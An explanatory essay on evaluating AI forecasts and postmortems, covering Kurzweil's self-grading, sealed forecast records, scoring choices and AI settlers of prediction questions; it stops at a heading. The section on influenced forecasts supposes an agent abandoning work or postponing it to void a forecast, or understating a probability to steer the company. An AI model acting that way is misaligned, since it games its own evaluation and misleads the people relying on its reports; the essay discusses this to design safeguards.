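# Self-Assessment and Independent Evaluation of AI Forecasts and Postmortems

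## What it means for a system to grade itself

Self-assessment is the practice of letting an AI system, or another run of the same model, judge its own forecasts, work or reports. Independent evaluation gives that task to a person, program or model whose evidence, errors and interests do not come from the system being judged. This choice arises in practice because a single system can state a probability, look up later what happened, decide whether the forecast came true, calculate a score and write the report on what went wrong. People faced the same choice long before AI systems did. In one well-documented case, the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions and got results that outsiders could not reproduce.

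The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one word or word fragment at a time. Further training makes them answer questions and follow instructions. Within a session, the model's input includes the conversation so far, which shapes what the model writes next. A new session of the same model starts without that conversation but with the same learned parameters, so the model keeps its habits. An agent is a language model with tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. If that software also stores every message, tool call and result, the stored log is the run record. The agent's summary at the end of its work is a separate text and can differ from what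 the run record shows.

A forecast is a statement about something not yet known, preferably with a date and a probability. An output is anything the system produces for its user, such as a program or an answer. A programmer can often test an output immediately, but a forecast cannot be graded until the outcome is known. A postmortem is a written account, after a result or a failure, of what happened, why, and what should change. A postmortem is also an output, so it too can be wrong.

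### Five jobs under one word

Suppose that on 1 March a company asks an agent whether a supplier will ship a new version of its database by 30 June, and the agent answers 70%. Someone will later have to evaluate this forecast, which can mean any of five different jobs.

The first step is to record the wording of the question, the 70% probability, the date and the rule that will decide the answer, in a place where nobody can quietly alter them. Only the forecasting session can supply the probability. A fresh session, another model or a person can check the wording for ambiguities, such as whether a test version counts as shipping. Fixed code is the natural choice for stamping the time and storing the entry out of the agent's reach.

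When a forecast's date arrives, someone or something has to decide what happened, using a rule stated in advance. Many writers call this step resolution. Code can do it if the answer is a published figure or a version number on a download page. If the rule contains a word like "widely" or "successfully", a person or model has to read the evidence and judge. The session that made the forecast can do this, but its own forecast of 70% is still in its input. A fresh session can work from the question and the evidence alone. Another model or a person can do the same without sharing the first model's training.

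Scoring turns the probability and the outcome into a number, and any of the candidates could do the calculation. A fixed formula in code gives the same result for the same inputs whoever runs it. A model or a person calculating by hand adds only the risk of an arithmetic error.

If the supplier missed the date, explaining the result means finding out, for instance, whether the agent overlooked a notice of delay or read it and gave it too little weight. The original session still has its own working in its input. A fresh session, another model or a person has to reconstruct what happened from the run record, which is slower. Code cannot explain a misjudgement, but it can list which pages the agent opened and when.

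The explanation then needs its own check. Code can check a claim in the postmortem that the agent searched the supplier's site twice by counting the searches in the run record. A person or a model has to judge whether the notice of delay caused the error. The session that wrote the postmortem may catch a mistake by rereading it, but a misreading that affected the draft can also affect the rereading. Experimenters have measured a bias of this kind in models' verdicts on their own work.

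An error in an early job carries through to the later ones. If settlement records the wrong outcome, the score will be wrong even if the arithmetic is exact. People can also easily assume that one job is objective because another is. A company that calculates scores with fixed code may believe its evaluation is objective, even though a model decided every outcome the code used.

### Calibration and discrimination

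Probability forecasts can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because wet and dry days get the same number. A second forecaster says 90% on each of the 30 wet days and 60% on each of the 70 dry days. He separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but his forecasts are poorly calibrated, since it never rained on the days he gave a 60% chance.

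Both ideas apply to a system's assessment of its own work. A model that rates every answer 80% likely to be right, and gets 80% of them right, is well calibrated, but its user can't tell from the ratings which answers need a second look.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil, who built early systems for optical character recognition and speech recognition, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Part of the book describes life in 2009. He attached no probabilities to those predictions, so nobody can compute his calibration, and the argument has been about what share of them came true. The predictions were in print, so nobody could alter them. But Kurzweil didn't specify how many separate predictions he had made, or how widespread a thing must be to count as "common".

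In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009, from a book by Ray Kurzweil, that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 102 were correct or "essentially correct". In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie gave the breakdown as 89 entirely correct, 13 likely to come true within a few years, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil instead counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and graded 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

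Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assessed Kurzweil's predictions independently. He first graded ten, chosen at random, and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one he could not classify. He thought one assessor was too few, so he recruited volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their verdicts on 172 statements from Kurzweil's book, and a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), describes the procedure. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a separate random order, worked down the list as far as they liked, and marked each statement true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to judge.

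| Who judged | What they counted | True or nearly so | Partial or undecided | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 531 assessments of 172 statements | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 204 assessments | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of assessments, so a statement judged by five people counts five times as much as one judged by a single person. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu (2022) calls such a sum meaningless because assessors chose arbitrarily which statements to rate. The objection looks weaker than he makes it for the nine volunteers, because Armstrong found only three departures from the assigned order in 531 assessments, and the figures moved by about one percentage point when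 he averaged over people instead. The objection is stronger against the Youtopia figures. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also treat these as the less rigorous set, because that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

Kurzweil and the more careful group therefore differ by more than forty points. Readers of Armstrong's results proposed several explanations, which are hard to separate.

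Vague wording is the most obvious problem with grading one's own forecasts. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, called them a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey that projected their 2015 share at about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil defended the prediction as true while quoting a very similar projection, 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. The two men more or less agreed about the chips but disagreed about what counted as common use.

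When a prediction can be read two ways, the grader has to choose one, and Kurzweil, grading his own, tended to choose the reading that came out true. He graded "cables are disappearing" correct, arguing that he had never claimed they were already gone. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he graded this "essentially correct" by including the phone, the camera and the printer on the desk, and by counting the cores of a multi-core chip as separate computers. He also passed his prediction of "continuous economic expansion" up to 2009, because the sentence began with "Despite occasional corrections" and real output in the United States had grown by 21% over the decade.

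The volunteers were not neutral readers either. Armstrong had told them to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction. This standard is defensible because it holds a forecaster to what his words conveyed at the time, but it pushes unclear items towards "false", much as Kurzweil's readings push them towards "correct". The volunteers were lenient about dates and counted anything that had come true by 2011. Lateness therefore explains little of the gap between their scores and Kurzweil's, and even without the 12 "essentially correct" items, his own figure would be 78%.

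Kurzweil attributes the disagreement to his critics not knowing what already exists. For example, an assessor who had never heard of displays that project an image onto the retina would mark that prediction false, although Kurzweil points out that several military units had used them for years. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil could equally be the one mistaken, believing that technologies were more advanced and widespread than they were. The same reader proposed showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments to see how many verdicts changed. If many did, ignorance would have been the cause, whereas if few did, the dispute would be over words or how charitably to read the predictions.

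A grader also has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. A volunteer in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and the clause that followed it, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. A failed prediction and its harmless qualifier therefore counted as one miss and one hit. Kurzweil similarly split his prediction that computer games would offer all-encompassing sights and sounds but no satisfactory sense of touch yet, and marked both halves correct. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a grader who separates them records four misses instead of one.

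On a few items, the evidence is enough to decide who was right. Kurzweil predicted that people would produce most text by dictation. He concedes in his discussion that they do not, yet he graded the prediction "partially correct". The published data cannot settle most items. Armstrong estimated that only about a quarter of the assessments came with a comment or justification, and he was reluctant to publish those. Finding out who was wrong about cables or body computers would require comparing both sides' reasons for each item.

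Armstrong concluded more firmly that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment", and Armstrong and colleagues inferred that he does not make good use of feedback. The direction of the gap fits that reading, but outsiders disagreed widely with one another. Luu, who read strictly and used a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, accepted 4 out of 59, or 7%. Another forecaster, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, found Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound" and had reached similar figures when grading forecasts from his own group. His agreement is weak support because he had the same occupation as Kurzweil and used much the same grading scale. Armstrong and colleagues are similarly cautious about any assessment that a forecaster commissions, which they count as self-assessment unless there are strong reasons to think the assessor is independent.

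People do not always grade themselves more leniently than others do. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions from 2004. When Yegge reviewed the same list, he thought people had been "a little too generous".

Kurzweil applies a stricter standard to himself when he has agreed to a rule beforehand. In 2002 he bet the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. They negotiated elaborate rules for running the test. Kurzweil writes that if a machine first passes in 2033, Kapor wins and the money goes to Kapor's foundation, although Kurzweil would still call his own vision of the future "essentially correct".

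## Recording a forecast so that it can be scored later

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed in advance on a rule for deciding their bet, but Kurzweil's book had no such rule. An agent's forecasts need one even more, because the session that made a forecast has usually ended by the deadline, so nobody can return to it to clarify what the forecast meant.

### The fields of a record

Suppose the supplier from the earlier example has shipped its new database. The company asks an agent to plan the move, and the agent's note ends with "the migration should go smoothly". Like "common use" in Kurzweil's predictions, "smoothly" is open to dispute, for instance if customers could not place orders for ten minutes during the weekend of the move. "Should" might mean 60% or 95%. The forecast also has no end date, so a fault that surfaces in October might count against it.

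The forecasting platform Metaculus includes a test for such wording in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* and credits it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant and asks whether that person could say definitely whether the event happened. A clairvoyant who had seen the whole weekend would still have to ask what "smoothly" meant. The following record passes the test.

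| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 47 in the agent's list of forecasts |
| Claim | All customer orders run on version 12 of the database by 06:00 UTC on 11 July 2027. Between 22:00 UTC on 10 July and that time, customers are unable to order for no more than 15 minutes in total. Nobody moves orders back to version 11 before the deadline. |
| Probability | 85% that all of this happens |
| Time made | 5 July 2027, 14:00 UTC |
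| Deadline | 18 July 2027, 06:00 UTC |
| Deciding source | The outside monitoring service's log for outages, and the database's connection log for versions. If the monitoring log is missing, the web server's log of failed orders. |
| Edge cases | A planned pause in ordering counts as an outage. Moving back a single table counts as moving back. Postponing the start because of a database fault counts as failure. |
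| Void | The company cancels or postpones the move, before it starts, for a reason unrelated to the database. |
| Who settles | The head of customer support, who has no part in the migration |
| Forecaster | Exact model version, instructions and tools |
| Which forecast counts | The last one logged before 22:00 UTC on 10 July 2027. Earlier ones stay in the list. |

A stranger with access to the logs could quickly settle a well-recorded forecast. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take one of its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle. It also asks writers to give a time zone and name a fallback source in case the main one stops publishing. Under its *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators check that dates are absolute, such as "September 26, 2021" rather than "after the opening of this question".

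People can also disagree about what ordinary words mean. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a dispute over the meaning of "regularly sell" and "restaurant", in which the parties had to appoint an arbiter to end it. Metaculus does not let people resolve questions they wrote. A corresponding rule for AI agents would bar an agent from deciding a forecast's edge cases in the same session in which it made the forecast.

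The version field matters because a company can change the model behind an agent while the agent keeps its name. If the record gives only the name, forecasts from different models end up in a single score. The same model with and without web search should also count as two forecasters.

If the agent raises its forecast to 99% an hour before the move, the owner could later pick whichever number looks better. Any of several rules about updates would prevent this. For example, in a 2024 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus kept each question open for 24 hours and counted only the final forecast. Corrections to the question need to be recorded too, and Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* has a change log for them, with a date, a username and a summary.

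### Fixing the record in time

Anyone who can edit the agent's own folder can change a record stored there, so the record is only as reliable as they are. The first step in the usual protection is to compute a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to find two files with the same string. A forecaster who publishes the string therefore commits to the file without showing it to anyone.

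The file must stay exactly as it was when it was hashed. *Staking Claims with Scheduled Tweets* (2020) reports that stray spaces ruined its author's first attempts. Short forecasts are also easy to guess. If the file holds a known question and a whole-number percentage, a reader can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing, and keeping it secret until the forecast is revealed, prevents this. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that works this way. Each agent submits a hash of its forecasts combined with a 32-byte secret. After the entry deadline, it publishes the forecasts and the secret, and a program recomputes the hash to check them.

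A hash cannot restore a lost file, so the next step is to deposit a copy with an outside archive. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a loss in a system Zhang built, in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them. The specification for one test had been saved in a temporary location and was gone when the final data were due to be opened. Zhang reconstructed it, and could confirm the reconstruction only because it reproduced an earlier result to six decimal places. The system now stores the specification with its log.

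The remaining step is to get a timestamp from someone else. A hash timestamped by the forecaster's own computer is weak evidence, since the forecaster controls the clock. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) describes its own seal, made on the researchers' machines, as "local" evidence, and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) makes the same admission. An Internet draft by Fassbender lists what the operator of a private log can do, including backdating entries and showing different versions to different auditors.

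OpenTimestamps, a free service, avoids this by using Bitcoin's public ledger, of which many computers keep copies. It collects hashes from many users, joins them in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It puts that hash in a Bitcoin transaction, which the network adds to the ledger in a dated block. The user keeps a list of the steps, which anyone can repeat on the original file to check whether they lead to the published block. Todd, who wrote the software, estimates that a block's date is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, which is precise enough for a forecast about next month but not for one about the same afternoon.

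Nakayashiki took all these steps before the experiment in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which tested whether the lessons that models write after chance failures mislead their later decisions. Nakayashiki made a manifest of SHA-256 hashes for 74 files, including the plan, prompts, analysis code and pilot records, and deposited the files on Zenodo, a public research archive. At 04:03 UTC on 9 October 2026, a check confirmed that anyone could open the deposit without an account. Twenty minutes later, the manifest's timestamp entered Bitcoin block 970581. The program that launched the experiment would not call any model until it verified the manifest, the Bitcoin record and the deposited files. After the run, Nakayashiki sealed the results in the same way, with a manifest covering 123,907 files, before running the planned analysis on them.

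The launch check addresses a weakness of timestamps in experiments. A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but it cannot show that the results did not exist yet. This hardly matters for most forecasts, because the outcome has its own public date. An experimenter, however, decides when to produce the results and could in principle have them before sealing the plan. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) sealed each step of the study, but for three steps the Bitcoin block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. Gracia acknowledges that the evidence for the order of plan and results in those steps comes from the study's own logs. Nakayashiki's launcher prevents that kind of slip, but it would not stop someone from cheating by running the experiment first with a different program.

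A lock can also protect the outcomes. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, recorded one hash over its plan, settings and analysis code. The lock on the 2026 prices checked that hash, and a log recorded every time anyone read the prices.

### Sealed forecasts that nobody sees

A valid seal shows that a file has not changed since a certain time. The file may still be wrong, or may "predict" something its author already knew. Gracia set some predictions after part of the result was known, and writes that registration in that study "establishes traceability, not bold predictions". In the electricity study, the researchers first froze their plan after all five price spikes in the test period had happened and the prices were public. They say they had not looked at those prices, but the seal cannot confirm this.

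A seal also cannot show that its owner made no other forecasts. Todd gives the example of a colleague who disputes what he wrote in a chat a year ago. Anyone who had foreseen the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat and later presented whichever one suited them.

After the 2014 football World Cup final, a Twitter account became famous for posts, dated before the match, that correctly predicted Germany would win 1–0 in extra time and Götze would score. In *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) pointed out that none of these events was improbable and that Twitter lets users delete posts. BuzzFeed News' *No, a Twitter Account Did Not Predict the Final Score* reports that the account had posted dozens of predictions and removed the ones that failed.

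The same trick works even if the cryptography is perfect. Suppose an agent seals forecasts for 200 events that are effectively coin tosses, giving one outcome a 90% probability each time. About 100 of the forecasts come true. The agent's owner opens those 100 and leaves the rest sealed. Every opened seal is valid, and the agent appears to have been right 100 times out of 100. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so a perfect score is zero. The opened forecasts score 0.01. All 200 together score 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

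Publishing only selected results can mislead even when each result is accurate. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052. The difference was well within the margins of error, yet four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the higher score would gain places by luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies does not depend on their view of their rivals.

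Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, with no right to withdraw one. For forecasts, the equivalent is a complete numbered list. The owner numbers each forecast when the agent makes it, includes the previous entry's hash in the new one, and regularly timestamps the latest hash with an outside service. If entry 117 is missing at the end, readers can see the gap. Rewriting an entry means changing every later hash, so the list would no longer match the timestamps. The owner should also publish voided forecasts, and readers should treat any entry the owner won't open as a probable miss.

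Zhang's trading system keeps a chained log of this kind, and *Hard to Fool* reports every campaign the system had run, most of them failures. In one campaign, the language model proposed a rule on its thirteenth run that had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 2.94 in the first test period and 3.34 in the second. In the final period, which the system allowed Zhang to open only once, the ratio was 0.26. Without the final result and the record of earlier runs, a reader would have had good reason to be impressed by the first two figures.

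A numbered list can include every forecast from one agent but omit the owner's other agents. Foresight Arena accepts one set of forecasts per agent in each round, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that nobody can report such a track record selectively. But anyone can register an agent, and a round has only about seven yes-or-no questions. In a seven-question round, an owner who registers 128 agents, one for each possible combination of answers, is certain to have one with a perfect score. Guaranteeing two perfect rounds would take 16,384 agents, so long records are harder to fake. A list that covers every agent an owner runs would be better, though outsiders would have to trust the owner not to keep a second list. An evaluator who sets the questions, knows who the entrants are and receives every answer directly doesn't have to trust the owner in this way.

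### Choosing the score and the comparison beforehand

An owner who publishes every forecast can still choose how to score them. Writing about its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus observed that once the results are in, somebody can usually find a scoring method that favours the outcome they prefer. When Metaculus gave related questions less weight in its provisional rankings, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th. A third bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with professional forecasters on the questions both had answered. That comparison left out a question on which the bot had given 1% to an event that happened, because the professionals had not forecast it. All of these methods are defensible, so somebody has to choose one before seeing the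 results.

For the migration agent, the company would write down the scoring formula, how to treat voided forecasts and how to weight several forecasts about the same weekend. It would also choose a baseline for the agent, such as the share of its past migrations that met the same conditions or an engineer's own estimate. It has to collect the engineer's estimate when the agent makes its forecast, because an engineer who already knows the outcome can't give an honest one. Foresight Arena records its baseline, the price on a betting market, at the entry deadline and scores each agent against it.

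The choice of cases needs to be fixed in advance too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits published claims about models that developers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. It froze its rules for including claims before calculating how much statistical support any claim had, so the claims could not have been picked to produce a striking result.

Some researchers go further and fix the wording of their conclusions in advance. The electricity study tested whether official market notices helped a model forecast price spikes. Its plan required the report to state that an improvement could not be attributed to the notices if most of it came from occasions without any notice. Nakayashiki registered a set phrase for each pattern of results. One model named one tool in its answer but gave a reason that favoured the other. Counting the reason would have changed the official reading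 for that model, but the plan was to count the answer, so Nakayashiki kept the reading and disclosed the problem in the paper.

Plans also fail. Gracia's first rule for finding uncorrected errors in legal texts was right in only 24 of 30 checks. Gracia changed the rule after seeing the failures and did not seal the new version. The study's main figure, 95.5%, depends on the changed rule. Readers know this because Gracia published a table of every departure from the plan, including lost bets.

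### Forecasts that the forecaster can influence

Everything so far assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. The migration agent's 85% forecast may affect it, because engineers who read the forecast might prepare less carefully, or the company might delay the move.

Scores normally reward honesty. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that this can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. In one of Chan's models, an event would have probability *p* if the forecast had no effect, and a forecast of *r* pulls the true probability towards itself:

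true probability = α*r* + (1 − α)*p*

Here α is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control). Suppose *p* is 70% and α is one third.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.200 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.197 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

A forecast of 90% gives the best expected score, although the forecaster knows that it will make the event only 77% likely. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it pushes the event towards certainty, and more certain events are easier to score well on. When misreporting carries no penalty and α is below one half, Chan's formula for the best report is *p* + α(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4α), cut off at 0 and 100%. Honest reporting remains best only at *p* = 50%.

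Chan also considers penalizing forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting. Larger penalties bring the best report closer to the truth, but under any strictly proper rule the two match only at 50%. A flat payment combined with an audit penalty would work in the model, but Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on software.

A forecast can influence its outcome and still be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction self-fulfilling if it equals what the forecaster believes after making it. The 90% in the table is not self-fulfilling, and a calibration check over many such forecasts would show the gap between 90% and 77%.

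An agent that carries out the migration has far more direct influence over the outcome. After forecasting a 10% chance of success, it could improve its score by giving up at the first warning. If its forecast looked likely to be wrong, it could also find an unrelated reason to postpone the migration, which would void the forecast. This problem can arise without any agent planning it, because a company that keeps whichever agents score best may keep those that make their own forecasts come true.

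The simplest protection is to score a forecast made by a session that had no part in the work, and to take the outcome from a log that the working agent cannot edit. The company, not the agent, should decide whether a postponement voids the forecast. Keeping the forecast sealed until the event is over stops readers from reacting to it, but the company then can't use it to decide whether to go ahead. *Staking Claims with Scheduled Tweets* suggests sealing election predictions in this way.

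*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses keeping the forecast useful by asking for a separate prediction for each action the reader might take. The agent would give one probability of success if the company moves on 10 July and another if it waits a month, and the company would score only the prediction for the action it took. The forecast could then no longer affect its own accuracy by changing the company's decision, but the agent could still influence which action the company takes. If it understates the chance of success in July and the company therefore waits, nobody tests the false number.

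## Deciding what happened

When a forecast's deadline passes, someone has to record the outcome as a 1 or a 0. The entry then looks like a measurement, even if it required judgment. An agent that settles its own forecasts can therefore grade itself generously, even unintentionally, without changing how the score is calculated. If it forecast 90% and the evidence is mixed, seeing that forecast may be enough to make it record a 1.

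The effect of wrong entries on the Brier score is easy to calculate. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't. Each correct entry adds an error of zero. Each entry that the settler gets the wrong way round adds an error of 1. If a share *e* of the entries are the wrong way round, the score is

*e* × 1 + (1 − *e*) × 0 = *e*

If 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of what is recorded, so careless recording narrows the gap between good forecasters and useless ones.

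Errors that favor the forecaster have the opposite effect. In the table below, an agent made 100 forecasts of 90%, and 80 of the events happened.

| Settler | Events recorded as having happened | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 80 | 0.170 |
| Gets 5 entries wrong at random | about 77 | 0.194 |
| Records 5 misses as hits | 85 | 0.130 |

Weather forecasters face a similar problem with imperfect instruments. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) shows that a perfect forecast looks overconfident when the measurements used to check it are noisy. The paper's remedy is to replace each score with the expected score given the noisy measurement, which requires knowing how the errors are distributed. A company can estimate its rate of random mistakes by rechecking a sample of outcomes. Mistakes that depend on the forecast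 are harder to correct, because their rate may differ between forecasts of 90% and 10%.

### Code that reads a data feed

The easiest way to settle a forecasting question is with a short program that fetches a published figure and compares it with the threshold in the question. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, settles some of its questions this way. According to Epoch AI, it generates these questions from databases such as Yahoo Finance and FRED, a collection of economic statistics, and takes in new outcomes every night. Once the program exists, settling another thousand questions takes almost no extra work, and the forecast can't influence the answer.

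Code typically fails by running as written but retrieving the wrong number. It may read a preliminary figure that the source later revises. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a guide to a large betting site, illustrates this risk with early results from NASCAR motor races. ForecastWatch, which compares weather forecasts with measurements, found that it had been using estimated elevations for some mountain stations. It corrected the elevations but did not rescore earlier days, and it tells readers to rely only on scores from after the correction for those stations.

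A mistake in code affects every case of the same kind, which makes it serious but also simple to repair. In a forecasting contest on the prize platform HeroX, an audit found that the scoring program had been leaving out the first day's forecast, and the organisers reran the scores. Fixing code doesn't help when a question's source stops publishing, or when the answer depends on a judgement that no database contains.

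### A language model that searches for the answer

A model with web search can settle questions that have no data feed. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test. In autumn 2025, the paper's system wrote 1,499 questions about regulation, court cases, diplomacy and similar subjects, and it settled them in January 2026. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked for each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker on those.

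An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The system had recorded one "no" as "yes" and one "yes" as "no", and had answered two questions it should have voided. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% from this sample, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The system appears to void too few questions. The expert voided three of the 100 questions, and the system caught only one of those. Across all 1,499 questions it voided five, but at the expert's rate it would have voided about 45. All five voids came from Opus 4.5, and the Gemini agents alone would have voided none. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rule allowed the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grants on its website between two dates.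 Gemini saw a "last updated" date in the right period on the current page and gave an answer. Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the period.

Models also tend to treat a failure to find evidence as evidence that nothing happened. This is reasonable for an invasion, which newspapers would report, but not for an entry on an official list. The Gemini agents wrongly settled a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because the additions did not show up in ordinary search results. Most agents have trouble with databases that require filling in a search form.

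This test also involved some self-assessment, because Gemini agents decided most of the outcomes used to score Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score of the forecasting models, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Two outcomes in a sample of 100 were reversed, which is too few to tell whether the overlap helped it.

Less capable models make many more mistakes when settling questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three older or smaller models on 1,189 questions that the betting exchange Kalshi had already settled. For each question, the models received the same packet of up to ten search results and could not search further. Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level, which it did. The packet contained only old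 forecasts of the index, and all three models answered "no".

Letting the three models vote raised accuracy only to about 83%. A majority vote would have reached about 91% if their errors had been independent, but when the DeepSeek model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, with 88% accuracy compared with 58%. When the models were unanimous and also reported high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time.

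Kota also tested debate, in which the models read one another's reasoning and answered again. Accuracy was 76%, and Kota attributes the low figure to confident models talking others out of correct answers. The counts don't support that explanation, because only 88 answers changed, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Accuracy must have been about as low before the models saw each other's arguments. The experiment gives no reason to use debate, but it doesn't show that debate does harm.

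An AI settler's accuracy depends heavily on the subject of the question. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a settler built on the older model GPT-4o was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones. Chainlink sells settlement services, but the pattern is plausible because political events, unlike sports matches, often have no official result. Kota puts the cost of one working AI settler at about half a cent per question, though agents that browse at length cost more.

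### People and panels

The expert who rechecked the 100 questions took an average of 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance, and up to 55 minutes on the hardest. At that rate, all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Bosse and colleagues treat the expert's verdicts as correct, as Kota does with Kalshi's, so neither study measures how often careful people get an outcome wrong. Such mistakes certainly happen, and Metaculus, where only administrators may settle questions, has a procedure for reversing a verdict it finds to be wrong. For a few especially important questions, it names a Resolution Council, an individual or group whose decision is final.

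The betting site Polymarket saves people's time by asking them to judge an outcome only when someone disputes it. It uses a system called UMA, in which a proposer puts down a deposit and states the outcome. If nobody disputes the proposal within a set period, it stands. Otherwise, holders of UMA's digital token vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours according to Kota.

Screening the proposers seems to help. Polymarket limited proposals on selected markets to 37 accounts with good records, though anyone could still dispute a proposal. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals then fell by 59% and disputes by 68% within about a month. The comparison is with the month before, so a change in the mix of questions may explain some of the drop.

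Questions are hardest to resolve when people agree on the facts but not on what the wording means. One Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and bettors disagreed about whether that was a suit. Token holders voted that it was not, and some of the losing bettors blamed concentrated voting power and subjective interpretation. A panel can decide such a question, but its decision doesn't define the disputed term.

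Models usually reach the same verdicts as these votes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best three agreed with the final outcome 88% to 90% of the time. However, the votes can be wrong, and although the models were told not to use reports published after the vote, nothing else prevented them from doing so. One of the three, Qwen Max, gave the same answer in all three of its runs on 96% of the questions but still disagreed with the outcome on 11%, so rerunning a model is a poor way to find its mistakes.

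### The WorldMonitor scorecard

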